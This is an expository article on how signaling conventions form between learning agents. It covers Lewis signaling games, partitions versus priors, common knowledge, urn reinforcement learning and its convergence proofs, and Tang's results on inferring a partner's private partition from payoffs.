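# How Learning Agents Come to Share Meanings for Signals When Each Is Unsure What the Other Believes

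## Signaling games, private beliefs and what it means to share a meaning

A signaling convention is a regular pairing of signals with meanings that agents follow because others do. Examples include words, flags, hand signs and traffic lights. A different pairing would usually have worked as well; English speakers could have called a dog something else. Philosophers, linguists, economists and biologists have all studied how such pairings begin. The question once looked hopeless because people seemed to need a language already in order to agree on their first words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell mocking the idea of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" deciding what to call a cow.

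Much later work starts from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to show that people can have a convention without ever agreeing to it. Two people rowing a boat fall into a rhythm without discussing it, because each wants to match the other and expects the other to keep the pace. *Convention for One* (2026) says Lewis's account is arguably still the received view but disputes one part of it, arguing that a single person can also have conventions, with their own past and future selves.

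Two agents who use the same signals may hold different beliefs. Each agent's beliefs affect what it takes a signal to mean, and neither agent can see the other's beliefs.

### Lewis's game

The simplest signaling game has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. A sender sees the state and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act. Both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise, so the sender has no reason to mislead.

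A lookout on a hill can see whether a boat is coming from the north or the south, and has a red flag and a blue flag. A partner on the beach sees only the flag and must run to the north or south landing. Each has four possible plans. *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007) gives the average payoff for every pair of plans, translated here into flags, when boats come equally often from either side.

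| Lookout's plan | Partner: red means north, blue means south | Partner: red means south, blue means north | Partner: always runs north | Partner: always runs south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for north, blue for south | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue for north, red for south | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always blue | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each entry is the total probability of the states in which the two plans together produce the right act. If the lookout's plan *s* maps each state *t* to a signal and the partner's plan *r* maps each signal to an act, the payoff is the sum of p(*t*) over every state *t* for which *r*(*s*(*t*)) is the right act.

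Two pairings earn 1. In both, every state gets its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly. Lewis called such pairings signaling systems. They are also Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing plans alone, and they are strict because a player who did so would do worse. Huttegger shows that in games of this kind, with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, the signaling systems are the only strict equilibria.

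Other equilibria are worse. Suppose the lookout always raises red and the partner always runs north. They meet half the boats, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If the lookout starts raising blue for southern boats, the partner still runs north, and the partner gains nothing by responding to color while the lookout raises only red. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because the sender uses the same signal in every state.

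Three states allow an intermediate case. Suppose boats can also come from the east, and add a white flag and an eastern landing. All three directions are equally likely. The lookout raises red for northern and southern boats and uses blue and white interchangeably for eastern ones. The partner runs north on red and east on blue or white. They succeed two times in three, and again neither can improve alone. The lookout can't do better for southern boats because no flag would make the partner run south. When the flag is red, north and south are equally likely, so the partner gains nothing by running south instead. To improve, the lookout would have to reserve white for southern boats and the partner would have to run south on white. This is a partial pooling equilibrium. Red is an ambiguous signal because its agreed meaning covers more than one state, while blue and white are synonyms.

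### Why the choice of system is a learning problem

Using red to mean north works as well as using blue, and the number of equally good systems grows quickly, from six with three states to 24 with four. Lewis made this arbitrariness part of his definition of a convention. People must prefer to conform if nearly everyone else does, and there must be another regularity they would have preferred to conform to if nearly everyone had followed it instead.

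Signals can be conventional even if the players don't realize that an alternative exists. The philosopher Tyler Burge raised this objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by imagining an isolated society whose members believe that their language is the only possible one. More recent critics, among them Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which seems right for most real signals. The flag game is fully arbitrary because nothing favors one system over another.

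The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this the "curse of symmetry". The lookout should raise red for north if the partner will read it as north, and the partner should read it as north if the lookout will use it that way. The payoffs are the same under either system, so something else has to break the tie.

Lewis proposed two tie-breakers. One is salience, since an option may stand out so plainly that everybody expects everybody else to pick it. Lewis's example is a scarecrow sunk to its chest in quicksand to warn travelers. Huttegger objects that a traveler must already see the scarecrow as standing for a person, which is part of the shared understanding that needed explaining. The objection is strong for the very first signals but weaker for people who already share a culture. The other tie-breaker is precedent. If the sender used red for north last time and the partner ran the right way,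 both have some reason to do the same again.

Precedent makes the outcome depend on history, so an agent who joins a partner cannot deduce which system is in use and has to learn it by playing. According to the entry on signaling in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, signals that begin with no connection to any state can acquire one if the players' interests align and they interact repeatedly. Simple trial-and-error learning, or reinforcement learning, is one way this can happen.

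### Two models of a private belief

The partner on the beach knows only the color of the flag. Most receivers know more, and the sender often cannot tell what else they know. Theorists have modeled the receiver's private beliefs in two ways.

One way to model what an agent privately knows is a partition, which divides the possible states into cells that do not overlap and together cover every state. The agent knows which cell contains the true state, but not which state in that cell is the true one. Suppose a building has a fan (1) and a pump (2) on the ground floor and a pump (3) and a fan (4) upstairs, and one of the four machines has broken down. Iris heard which floor the noise came from, so her partition is {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Paul checked for leaking water, which only pumps produce, so his is {2, 3} and {1, 4}. A dispatcher who knows that machine 2 has failed radios the word "pump",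 which covers machines 2 and 3. Iris already knows the machine is on the ground floor, so she can identify it as machine 2. Paul already knew it was a pump, so he learns nothing and has to guess between machines 2 and 3.

A prior is an agent's probabilities for the states before it hears a signal. *Signaling Under Uncertainty* (Brochhagen, 2020) uses priors to stand for everything beyond literal meaning that makes one interpretation come to mind before another, such as the setting or past habits of speech. Its smallest example has two states and three messages. One message is true only of state 1, another only of state 2, and the third of both. The third message could be the word "bat", with the animal as state 1 and the sports equipment as state 2. One possible receiver gives the animal a probability of 0.9, and another gives the equipment 0.9.

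A literal-minded receiver multiplies the prior probability of each state by 1 if the message is true in that state and by 0 if it is false, then rescales the results to add up to 1. "Bat" is true in both states, so it leaves the prior unchanged. The receiver whose prior for the animal was 0.9 concludes with probability 0.9 that the speaker means the animal, while the receiver whose prior was 0.1 concludes with probability 0.9 that the speaker means the equipment. Their different priors lead to different interpretations because the signal is ambiguous. The message that is true only of the animal would have made both receivers certain that the speaker meant the animal.

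The two models allow different kinds of misunderstanding. Iris's cell and the meaning of an honest signal both contain the true state, so their overlap does too. The same is true for Paul. One of them may end up with a vaguer reading than the other, but their readings cannot contradict each other. Different priors, however, can produce contradictory readings. The two people who hear "bat" have the same dictionary and evidence but reach opposite conclusions.

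### Three senses of sharing a meaning

Saying that two agents share a meaning can mean any of three things. The agents may succeed together because the receiver acts correctly on the signal. They may interpret the signal the same way, connecting it with the same states, including states that have not come up yet. Or they may know that they interpret it the same way.

Agents can coordinate successfully without sharing an interpretation. Lewis describes two people whose telephone call is cut off. Yesterday the original caller called back, which fits two rules: "the original caller calls back" and "this particular person calls back". Their history would still fit both rules if one of them, Maya, placed every call for a month and called back whenever the line dropped, while the other, Tom, waited. They would reconnect every time, but Maya might be following the first rule and Tom the second.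 If so, the first time Tom placed a call and the line dropped, both would wait.

Agents may succeed without communicating. If nine boats in ten come from the north, a partner who ignores the flags and always runs north will be right 90% of the time. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often the receiver could have been right without the signal.

Agents can also interpret a signal the same way and still fail. In the three-flag game, the lookout and the partner may agree completely that red covers north and south and still miss every southern boat.

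Agents can also interpret a signal the same way without knowing that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a couple who lose each other in a department store and meet because both go to the second floor. Each went there wrongly believing that the other would go there mindlessly. Lewis refused to call such a meeting a convention, because a convention requires people to have correct beliefs about one another.

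Success is the easiest of the three to observe, and writers often treat evidence of it as evidence of the other two. Huttegger identifies signaling systems with strict equilibria, then says that the members of a population with such a system understand each other by virtue of a convention. If "understand" means that their plans match, this step is sound in that game, because a receiver who sees only the signal can be right in every state only if the two plans fit together. The inference is weaker if the score is less than perfect, if some states have not come up, or if the receiver has private information. Even in the ideal case, success does not show that the agents know their plans match, and Huttegger grants that the agents in an evolutionary model may know very little.

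### Common ground and common knowledge

Common ground is the information that partners mutually take for granted. The entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. For their plan to be common ground, each must expect to be there, assume that they both expect it, and assume that they both make that assumption. Some common ground is personal, built up by particular people through things they have done together. Communal common ground, which strangers have to start from, comes from belonging to the same group, such as English speakers or dentists.

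A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Before the dispatcher calls, both mechanics know that the upstairs fan, machine 4, is not the broken one. Iris knows because the noise came from the ground floor, and Paul knows because he found water. But for all Paul can tell, the broken machine is the upstairs pump, in which case Iris would have heard a noise upstairs and would still suspect the upstairs fan. So Paul does not know that Iris knows, and the fact is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. The economist Robert Aumann turned this kind of reasoning into a general test for agents with partitions. In this example, a fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state Paul cannot rule out, in every state Iris could not rule out if she were in one of those, and so on.

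The endless list is implausible as psychology. The first four levels alone contain 30 separate propositions for Ken and Maggy, and more than 11,000 for a group of ten. Lewis offered a finite substitute, a shared basis. Ken and Maggy's spoken agreement is one, because both know that it took place, and it indicates to each of them that the other knows this and that they will meet. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because what people hold in this way may not be knowledge, or even true.

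Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Differences in private information, modeled as different partitions, therefore cannot alone sustain a disagreement that is common knowledge. The theorem does not cover agents who start from different priors, and they may go on disagreeing even after each has told the other exactly what they think.

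An open announcement is the usual way to create common knowledge. If the dispatcher says "pump" on a channel that both mechanics can hear, and each can tell that the other is listening, it becomes common knowledge that the upstairs fan is not to blame. This works only if both already take for granted that "pump" means the same thing to each of them. Skyrms raised this objection to Lewis, who had used common knowledge to explain why signaling conventions are stable. If agents need some earlier way of communicating to get common knowledge, the explanation of one language depends on another. Whether agents need common knowledge at all is still disputed.

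## How a convention forms by trial and error

To arrive at a signaling system, the lookout and the partner on the beach only need to remember what has worked. Neither has to form any belief about the other. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, note that players who learn this way may not realize that they are coordinating, or even that they are playing a communication game.

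### Learning with urns

The lookout has two urns, one for northern boats and one for southern boats. Each starts with one red ball and one blue ball. When a boat appears, the lookout draws a ball at random from the urn for that direction, raises a flag of that color and puts the ball back. The partner has an urn for each flag color, and each starts with one ball marked "north" and one marked "south". The partner draws from the urn for the flag that is flying and runs to the landing marked on the ball. If they meet the boat, each player adds another ball like the one they drew to the same urn. If they miss it, the urns stay as they were.

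The chance of choosing an option is therefore proportional to the number of times it has succeeded plus one, for the ball it started with. *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this rule, usually called Roth-Erev learning, to work by Harley in evolutionary game theory (1981) and by Roth and Erev in economics (1995). Theorists still use the urn picture, for instance in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025).

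Here are four possible rounds, with boats equally likely to come from either side.

| Round | What happens | Lookout's north urn | Lookout's south urn | Partner's red urn | Partner's blue urn | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 1 blue | 1 north, 1 south | 1 north, 1 south | 50.0% |
| 1 | Northern boat, red flag, partner runs north: success | 2 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 1 blue | 2 north, 1 south | 1 north, 1 south | 51.4% |
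| 2 | Southern boat, red flag, partner runs north: failure | 2 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 1 blue | 2 north, 1 south | 1 north, 1 south | 51.4% |
| 3 | Southern boat, blue flag, partner runs south: success | 2 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 2 blue | 2 north, 1 south | 1 north, 2 south | 55.6% |
| 4 | Northern boat, red flag, partner runs north: success | 3 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 2 blue | 3 north, 1 south | 1 north, 2 south | 58.7% |

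The first success was luck, but it affected southern boats as well as northern ones. The partner now runs north on two red flags in three, so if the lookout raises red for a southern boat, they succeed only one time in three, compared with one time in two for blue. Blue is therefore the better signal for south before it has ever worked. The chance that the next success will strengthen the system in which red means north and blue means south is 68% after round 1 and 86% after round 4.

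An early lead for one convention can also vanish. Suppose the second success had come when the lookout raised red for a southern boat and the partner happened to run south. The lookout would then have favored red two to one for boats from either side, so the partner could have learned nothing about a boat's side from either flag, and the chance of success would have fallen back to 50%.

One formula covers all these cases. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of red and blue balls in the lookout's north urn, and *c* and *d* the numbers of red and blue balls in the south urn. Each success adds matching balls on both sides, so the partner's red urn always holds *a* north balls and *c* south balls, and the blue urn holds *b* and *d*. The chance of success is

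1/2 + (*ad* − *bc*)² / 2*D*,

where *D* is the product of the totals in the four urns. The chance is never below one half, and it equals one half only when *ad* = *bc*, which means that the lookout raises red equally often for boats from either side.

### What the proofs cover

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that the share of successful rounds in this game approaches 1 with probability 1. If the players start with one ball of each kind, they are equally likely to end up with either of the two signaling systems.

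Their proof follows the quantity *ad* − *bc*, with the ball counts turned into proportions. This quantity tends to rise when it is above zero and fall when it is below. It could in principle stay at zero forever, but the random draws keep moving it away. The hardest step was to show that neither flag gradually drops out of use.

The theorem assumes that each boat is equally likely to come from either side, whatever happened before. The players may start with any positive numbers of balls, though the two systems may then not be equally likely. The result describes only the long run, not how many rounds the players need to understand each other.

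With three states, success is no longer certain. Argiento and colleagues saw some simulations end in partial pooling, like the three-flag pattern in which red covers both north and south. But urn learning is slow, and they couldn't tell whether those runs had settled, so they left the question open. Hu and colleagues answered it for any number of equally likely states, with one right act for each state and any number of signals. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but the limit may be less than the maximum.

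Each pattern the players can end up with can be drawn as a diagram, with a line between each state and every signal that the sender keeps using for it. Hu and colleagues proved that the players have a positive probability of ending with any pattern in which every state and signal has a line, and each connected group contains only one state or only one signal. The three-flag pattern qualifies because north, south and red form a group with one signal, and east, blue and white form a group with one state. Two learners can therefore stay at a success rate of two in three forever. With two states and two signals, only the signaling systems qualify. The theorem does not give the probability of getting stuck.

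The proof also shows why they can fail to escape. Late in the game, the lookout's south urn may hold thousands of red balls and a single white one, while the partner's white urn holds thousands of east balls and a single south one. White can start to mean south only if they draw both rare balls in the same round. After *k* rounds, the chance of each draw is roughly 1/*k*, so the chance of both is roughly 1/*k*². These chances add up to a finite total however long the game lasts, so there is a positive probability that the two balls are never drawn together.

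A pair who use only red in the two-flag game are better off. The lookout rarely raises blue, but the partner has no strong habit of misreading it, so the chance of a success with blue shrinks only about as fast as 1/*k*. The sum of these chances over the rounds grows without limit.

Both theorems assume that the states are equally likely. Suppose instead that nine boats in ten come from the north. At the start, nine successes in ten will involve northern boats, whichever flag the lookout raises, so both of the partner's urns fill with north balls. In simulations of the two-state game with unequal probabilities, Argiento and colleagues found that the receiver could end up ignoring the signal and always choosing the act that suits the more common state. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* also reports that uneven probabilities make pooling more likely.

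Evolving populations, in which successful strategies spread, can get stuck too. Huttegger found that partial communication may evolve with positive probability under standard evolutionary dynamics. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms explains that a few newcomers who respond to signals average a payoff of only 0.5 against a population that pools. The natives do no better than this when the states are equally likely, but they do better when one state is more common. The larger the difference in probability, the more often the population ends up pooling.

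Senders can learn to signal even when each has only partial knowledge of the state. Argiento and colleagues also simulated a game with four states, two senders and a receiver. One sender knows only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the other knows only whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}, so the receiver can identify the state only by combining their signals. In the simulations the three players always learned to signal, but no proof covers this case.

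### When both sides are learning and talk is costly

The urn players can't give up on signaling. The lookout always raises a flag, the partner always looks at it, and neither loses any reward by doing so. Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues (2006) dropped these assumptions in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* and argued that trial and error then fails to produce a convention.

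In their game a speaker is in one of two equally likely states and can say X, say Y or stay silent. Speaking has a cost. A listener can pay to listen and then guesses the state. Both get 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. If both communicate, the average reward before costs is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*q*X − *q*Y),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the speaker's probabilities of saying X in states 1 and 2, and *q*X and *q*Y are the listener's probabilities of guessing state 1 after X and after Y. With a perfect code the reward is 1. In the experiments all four probabilities started at random between 0.4 and 0.6, so each difference was at most 0.2 and the starting reward was at most 0.04. Almost any cost is higher than that. The speaker learns to talk less and the listener learns to listen less, and by the time they might have stumbled on a code, both have learned that communication doesn't pay.

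Lőrincz and colleagues compared several learning methods, averaging over 1,000 runs of up to 1,000 episodes. A run succeeded if the pair guessed correctly 100 times in a row. When neither agent explicitly modeled the other, pairs succeeded less often as the cost rose. The researchers then let agents see their partner's rewards and estimate its habits from its past behavior. A "1-step" agent chose its best reply to those habits, while a "2-step" agent chose on the assumption that its partner would adapt to it. A 2-step agent and a 1-step agent agreed almost at once after about ten episodes of observation. Two 2-step agents succeeded only about half the time. Each kept to its initial leaning and waited for the other to adapt, so they agreed only if their leanings happened to match.

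Agents can form a convention without modeling each other. Argiento and colleagues proved that two learners with no model of each other succeed when signaling carries no penalty. Even with a penalty, Lőrincz and colleagues found that a standard learning method with no explicit model of the partner succeeded, though slowly, once the agents had access to each other's rewards. They also grant that an agent can learn from a partner who has stopped changing, but they showed that two agents learning at the same time may abandon communication before it becomes beneficial. The agents that did model their partners had an easy task because there were only two states. A listener who learned that a guess was wrong knew what the state must have been, and could work out what the speaker meant. With three states, a wrong guess would leave two possibilities.

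### A sender that imagines the receiver's inference

Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, attached no penalty to sending signals but set the payoffs so that a wrong act could be nearly as good as the right one. One of their tests was the climbing game, which has three states and three acts. In the second state, act 2 has the highest payoff, but act 3 is almost as good and loses less if the receiver has misread the signal. Ordinary learners often settled on the safer act 3. The receiver then chose the same act in states 2 and 3, so the sender had little reason to signal them differently, and without different signals the receiver could not improve.

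Their remedy changes only the sender. The sender keeps a learned habit for each state, but before sending anything it asks how probable the true state would be to a receiver who knew those habits. For state *s* it sends the message *m* with the highest value of

p(*s* | *m*) = p(*m* | *s*) p(*s*) / Σ p(*m* | *s*′) p(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all states *s*′. If no state currently uses a message, Bhatt and Buro set this probability to 1, which encourages the sender to try it. Suppose the lookout's habits are red for north and south and blue for east, with white unused. For a southern boat, red would give a probability of 1/2, blue would give 0 and white counts as 1. The lookout raises white, which is the change needed to escape partial pooling.

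With a receiver trained by ordinary trial and error, this sender reached the best policy in the climbing game in about 300 episodes. Bhatt and Buro also tried 1,000 random payoff tables with three states and three acts, and 1,000 with 32 of each. Their method reached the optimum in nearly all runs, more reliably than the alternatives. One alternative, a sender that modeled the receiver's actual behavior and chose the best message for it, often got stuck because the best reply to a receiver with bad habits can keep those habits going. An idealized model of a partner can therefore be more useful than an accurate one while the partner is still learning.

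The advantage was less clear in a larger task, where one agent could see a treasure and the other could reach it. With the new sender, 11 of 12 runs scored higher than is possible without communicating, compared with 5 of 12 for ordinary learners. But an earlier method that rewards senders for informative messages succeeded in all 12 runs when Bhatt and Buro reimplemented it, with a higher average score. The benefit may come mostly from pushing the sender to use all its signals, whether or not it simulates anyone's inference.

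The method also does not account for private beliefs. The sender imagines a receiver who knows the sender's habits and shares the sender's prior estimate of how likely each state is. A real receiver with a different prior could draw a different conclusion from the same message, and the sender could not detect this from the calculation.

### Starting without feedback

Every learner described so far finds out whether a signal worked. Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, object that this assumes too much. If a speaker can point to the intended object to confirm or correct a guess, the speaker and listener already have a way to communicate that meaning, which the new signal only duplicates. They extend the objection to animal alarm calls, arguing that being caught by a predator communicates failure at least as forcefully as pointing does.

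The objection is convincing for pointing, but less so for predators and boats. The partner who runs to the wrong landing sees that there is no boat, without needing a convention to learn this. Urn learning can therefore explain signals that guide actions with visible results, but it less easily explains words used to talk about things, where a misunderstanding may have no visible consequence.

Blythe and Fisch built a model in which agents never learn whether a signal succeeded. Agents in a population meet in pairs, and before any signal, each assigns probabilities to the possible topics. The sender picks a topic and produces a signal from its memories of how others have expressed that meaning. The receiver combines its own expectations about the topic with its own signaling habits to choose an interpretation. It assumes this interpretation is correct and stores it as a new memory, while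 older memories fade.

Differences between agents' signaling habits turn chance patterns into conventions. Suppose one agent uses a signal for some meaning 80% of the time and another uses it 60% of the time. Learning pulls each toward their average of 70%, but the strength of the pull also depends on *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the agent's current rate of use. This is 0.16 for the first agent and 0.24 for the second. In the model's units, the first agent's rate therefore falls by 0.016 while the second's rises by 0.024, which raises the average by 0.004. If both had started at 70%, neither rate would have changed. Across a population, a signal that happens to be in the majority for some meaning becomes more common until it is the convention.

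For large, well-connected populations, Blythe and Fisch derived the condition under which communication arises from a start in which signals carry no information:

λα < *C*(1 − *V*)(*A* − (1 − *V*)/(1 + *V*)).

Here λ is the rate of forgetting and α is how much variety agents expect in the signals for a meaning. *C* measures how much the likely topics change from one meeting to the next, *A* measures how well the partners' expectations about the topic match, and *V* measures how much agents differ in their signaling habits. *C*, *A* and *V* are each at most 1. If *V* is 0, the right-hand side cannot be positive, so a population of identical agents never starts to form a convention. If *V* is 0.5, *A* must be greater than 1/3. Very large differences in signaling habits also prevent communication, because the factor 1 − *V* approaches 0.

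Simulations agreed well with the formula. They also agreed with a surprising result about feedback. In the model, learners who get feedback can form a convention from scratch only if there are fewer than 1/λα meanings. This limit is 2,000 when λ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, values that Blythe and Fisch used in some of their simulations. When there are too many meanings, early guesses fail so often that no chance pairing of a signal with a meaning can become established. There is no such limit without feedback. Blythe and Fisch still expect feedback to matter in everyday conversation and in learning an existing language.

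The analysis does not cover two isolated partners, though in small groups chance alone sometimes produced a working system. It also depends on agents having similar expectations about the topic before anyone signals. In the simulations, the receiver's probabilities for the topics were identical to the sender's with probability *A* and independent of them otherwise. Differences in how agents signal can start a convention, but one is harder to form when agents expect to talk about different things. Agents can do without feedback only if their priors about the topic match well enough.

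## How an agent infers its partner's private beliefs from results

Agents can learn what a signal means from their successes and failures. Once they agree on the meaning, one agent can also use these results to learn what the other already knows. If a receiver does better than the signal alone would allow, it must have known something beforehand, and the sender can try to infer what. *Ambiguity Preference and Context Learning in Uncertain Signaling* (Tang, 2020) presents a game built around this inference.

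Tang wanted to explain why languages keep ambiguous words such as "mole", which can mean an animal, a spot on the skin or a spy. A common answer is that context clarifies the meaning, so speakers can manage with fewer words. Santana's *Ambiguity in Cooperative Signaling* (2014) modeled this by giving receivers independent information to combine with the signal and by penalizing complex signaling strategies. Tang points out that the context in Santana's model is common knowledge from the start, whereas the players in Tang's game have to discover it.

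### A game with hidden partitions

The game has a finite number of equally likely states, with one right act for each. Both players know the conventional meaning of every signal, which may cover several states. Each player's private belief is a partition. Tang prefers partitions to probabilities because they show what an agent's information is about, not only how confident the agent is.

In each round, the sender sees the state and sends the signal that covers it. The receiver knows which cell of its own partition contains the state, and keeps only the states that are both in that cell and in the signal's meaning. It then chooses the set *A* of acts that are right for those states. Both players earn 1/|*A*| if *A* contains the right act, where |*A*| is the number of acts in the set, and 0 if it does not. If *s*(*t*) is the meaning of the signal for state *t*, and *B*(*t*) is the receiver's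 cell, the payoff is

1 / |*s*(*t*) ∩ *B*(*t*)|.

The true state is always in the overlap, so an honest sender never earns 0.

The four machines from the earlier example stand for the states: the ground-floor fan (1), the ground-floor pump (2), the upstairs pump (3) and the upstairs fan (4). One of them breaks down each day. Iris can always hear which floor the noise comes from, so her partition is 12|34, where the bar separates the cells. Her colleague Nora can see only the ground-floor fan from her desk, so her partition is 1|234. They take turns reading the fault report, which names the broken machine, and radioing the other. They have two words, "downstairs" for machines 1 and 2 and "upstairs" for machines 3 and 4. A double bar separates the meanings of signals, so this language is 12||34. This is Tang's first example, with the machines added.

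Suppose Iris is the sender. When machine 2 fails, she says "downstairs". Nora can see that the ground-floor fan is running, so she knows the pump has failed, and they earn 1. When machine 3 fails, Iris says "upstairs". Nora can't tell which of the two upstairs machines has failed, and they earn 1/2.

Iris doesn't know what Nora can see, but she can calculate what they would earn under each partition Nora might have. Tang assumes Iris knows the partition has two cells, and lists three candidates.

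| Nora's possible cells | Payoff if machine 1 or 2 fails | Payoff if machine 3 or 4 fails |
|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 1/2 | 1 |

If a downstairs machine fails first, they earn 1. Only 1|234 predicts this, so Iris has her answer after one round. If an upstairs machine fails first, the payoff of 1/2 rules out only 123|4, and Iris has to wait for a downstairs failure to rule out 12|34. Half of all failures are downstairs, so she needs two rounds on average.

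Nora can learn about Iris in the same way when she is the sender. Every round then earns 1/2, because Iris learns nothing from "downstairs" or "upstairs" that she has not already heard. An upstairs failure rules out 123|4 and a downstairs failure rules out 1|234, so Nora needs one failure of each kind, which takes three rounds on average.

### When payoffs are enough

Tang calls two candidate beliefs distinguishable if they would produce different payoffs in at least one state. Tang proves that the sender can learn the receiver's private belief if every pair of candidates on the sender's list is distinguishable.

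The proof is a procedure for shortening the list of candidate beliefs, which is finite because the number of states is finite. The sender calculates the payoff that each candidate predicts in each state, then picks two candidates to compare. The two must predict different payoffs in at least one state, and repeated play will sooner or later produce that state. The actual payoff can match at most one of the two predictions, and the sender discards any candidate whose prediction was wrong. Each comparison therefore removes at least one candidate, so a finite number of comparisons leaves only one. This must be the true belief, since its predictions are always correct.

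Tang illustrates the idea with a conversation in which Ann asks Bob whether he is going to the bank. She can't tell whether he means a riverbank or a financial bank if he says he goes there every day, but she can if he says he has an appointment with the financial manager. The comparison is loose because Ann learns from what Bob says rather than from a payoff, but in both cases evidence helps only if the possibilities being compared predict different evidence.

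Tang's second example shows how learning can fail. It has six states and the signals 12||34||56. One player's partition is 123|456 and the other's is 12|3456. Each player considers five candidates.

| Receiver's possible cells | Payoff in states 1 and 2 | Payoff in states 3 and 4 | Payoff in states 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
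| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When the player with 12|3456 is the receiver, the payoff is 1/2 in every round. The sender can rule out three candidates but can't distinguish 12|3456 from 1234|56, however long they play. Both partitions divide the states at a point where one signal's meaning ends and another's begins, so the receiver's private information adds nothing to the signal and doesn't affect the payoff.

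Learning succeeds when the roles are reversed. The receiver now has 123|456, the only candidate that predicts a payoff of 1 in states 3 and 4. Tang's theorem does not cover this case, because the list still contains two candidates that the sender can't distinguish. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, as does the version in Tang's 2021 extension, *Ambiguity and context learning in signalling games*.

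A sender can learn its partner's actual belief from payoffs if and only if every other candidate belief predicts a different payoff in at least one state. Repeated play will then eliminate the other candidates, whereas no result can rule out a candidate that predicts the same payoff in every state. Tang's stronger condition guarantees that the sender can learn the belief whichever candidate is true. *Learning Decision Criteria from Play* (Galeazzi and Madsen, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a related problem, in which players' actions reveal the rules they use to make decisions.

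### A longer list of candidates

The success in Tang's first example depends on the list of candidates. The list includes only three of the seven two-cell partitions of four states, but the same calculation also applies to the other four.

| Payoff if machine 1 or 2 fails | Payoff if machine 3 or 4 fails | Two-cell partitions that predict these payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | {1} and {2, 3, 4}; {2} and {1, 3, 4} |
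| 1/2 | 1 | {3} and {1, 2, 4}; {4} and {1, 2, 3} |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| 1 | 1 | {1, 3} and {2, 4}; {1, 4} and {2, 3} |

Iris can no longer learn Nora's partition. Nora might be watching the ground-floor fan, which gives 1|234, or the ground-floor pump, which gives 2|134. In either case, Nora can identify the broken machine when it is downstairs and has to guess when it is upstairs. If Iris assumes that the partition has two cells, 12|34 is the only one with a unique pattern of payoffs, earning 1/2 every time. Without that assumption, she can't distinguish it from the partition of a receiver with no private information, who would also earn 1/2 every time. She then can't identify any of the 15 possible partitions of four states with this language.

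Tang's three candidates are the partitions in which each cell is an unbroken run of numbers. This restriction makes sense if the states have a natural order. If they were four temperatures, for instance, the receiver might know only whether the temperature was above some threshold. The sender would still need a reason to believe the receiver's information took this form, and it can't always get one from the payoffs.

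A sender whose list of candidates is too short may become certain of something false. If Nora is really watching the pump but Iris considers only Tang's three candidates, Iris will conclude after the first downstairs failure that Nora is watching the fan, and no later payoff will contradict this. Iris can detect other errors. If Nora's partition were 13|24, Nora would always identify the broken machine. Once a machine had failed on each floor, Iris would have eliminated every candidate and would know that her list was wrong.

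Some agents' knowledge doesn't form a partition. Crescenzi (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*, gives the example of Bob, who recognizes state 1 when it occurs. In state 2 he thinks either state is possible, because he fails to reason that he would have recognized state 1. With a signal that covered both states, Bob would earn 1 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2. Under any partition, his payoffs would be equal in the two states, because he could either tell them apart or not. A sender who considered only partitions would therefore rule out all of them.

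Even with a complete list of candidates, the sender can learn from payoffs only which group of candidates contains the true one. A payoff depends only on how many states remain after the receiver combines the signal with its own information, so the sender can't tell from it whether the receiver could distinguish two states that have different signals. *Common Identification and Common Learning* (Cripps, 2024) describes a similar limit for agents who accumulate private evidence about an unknown state. If their evidence is not rich enough, they learn only a partition of the possibilities, however much they collect.

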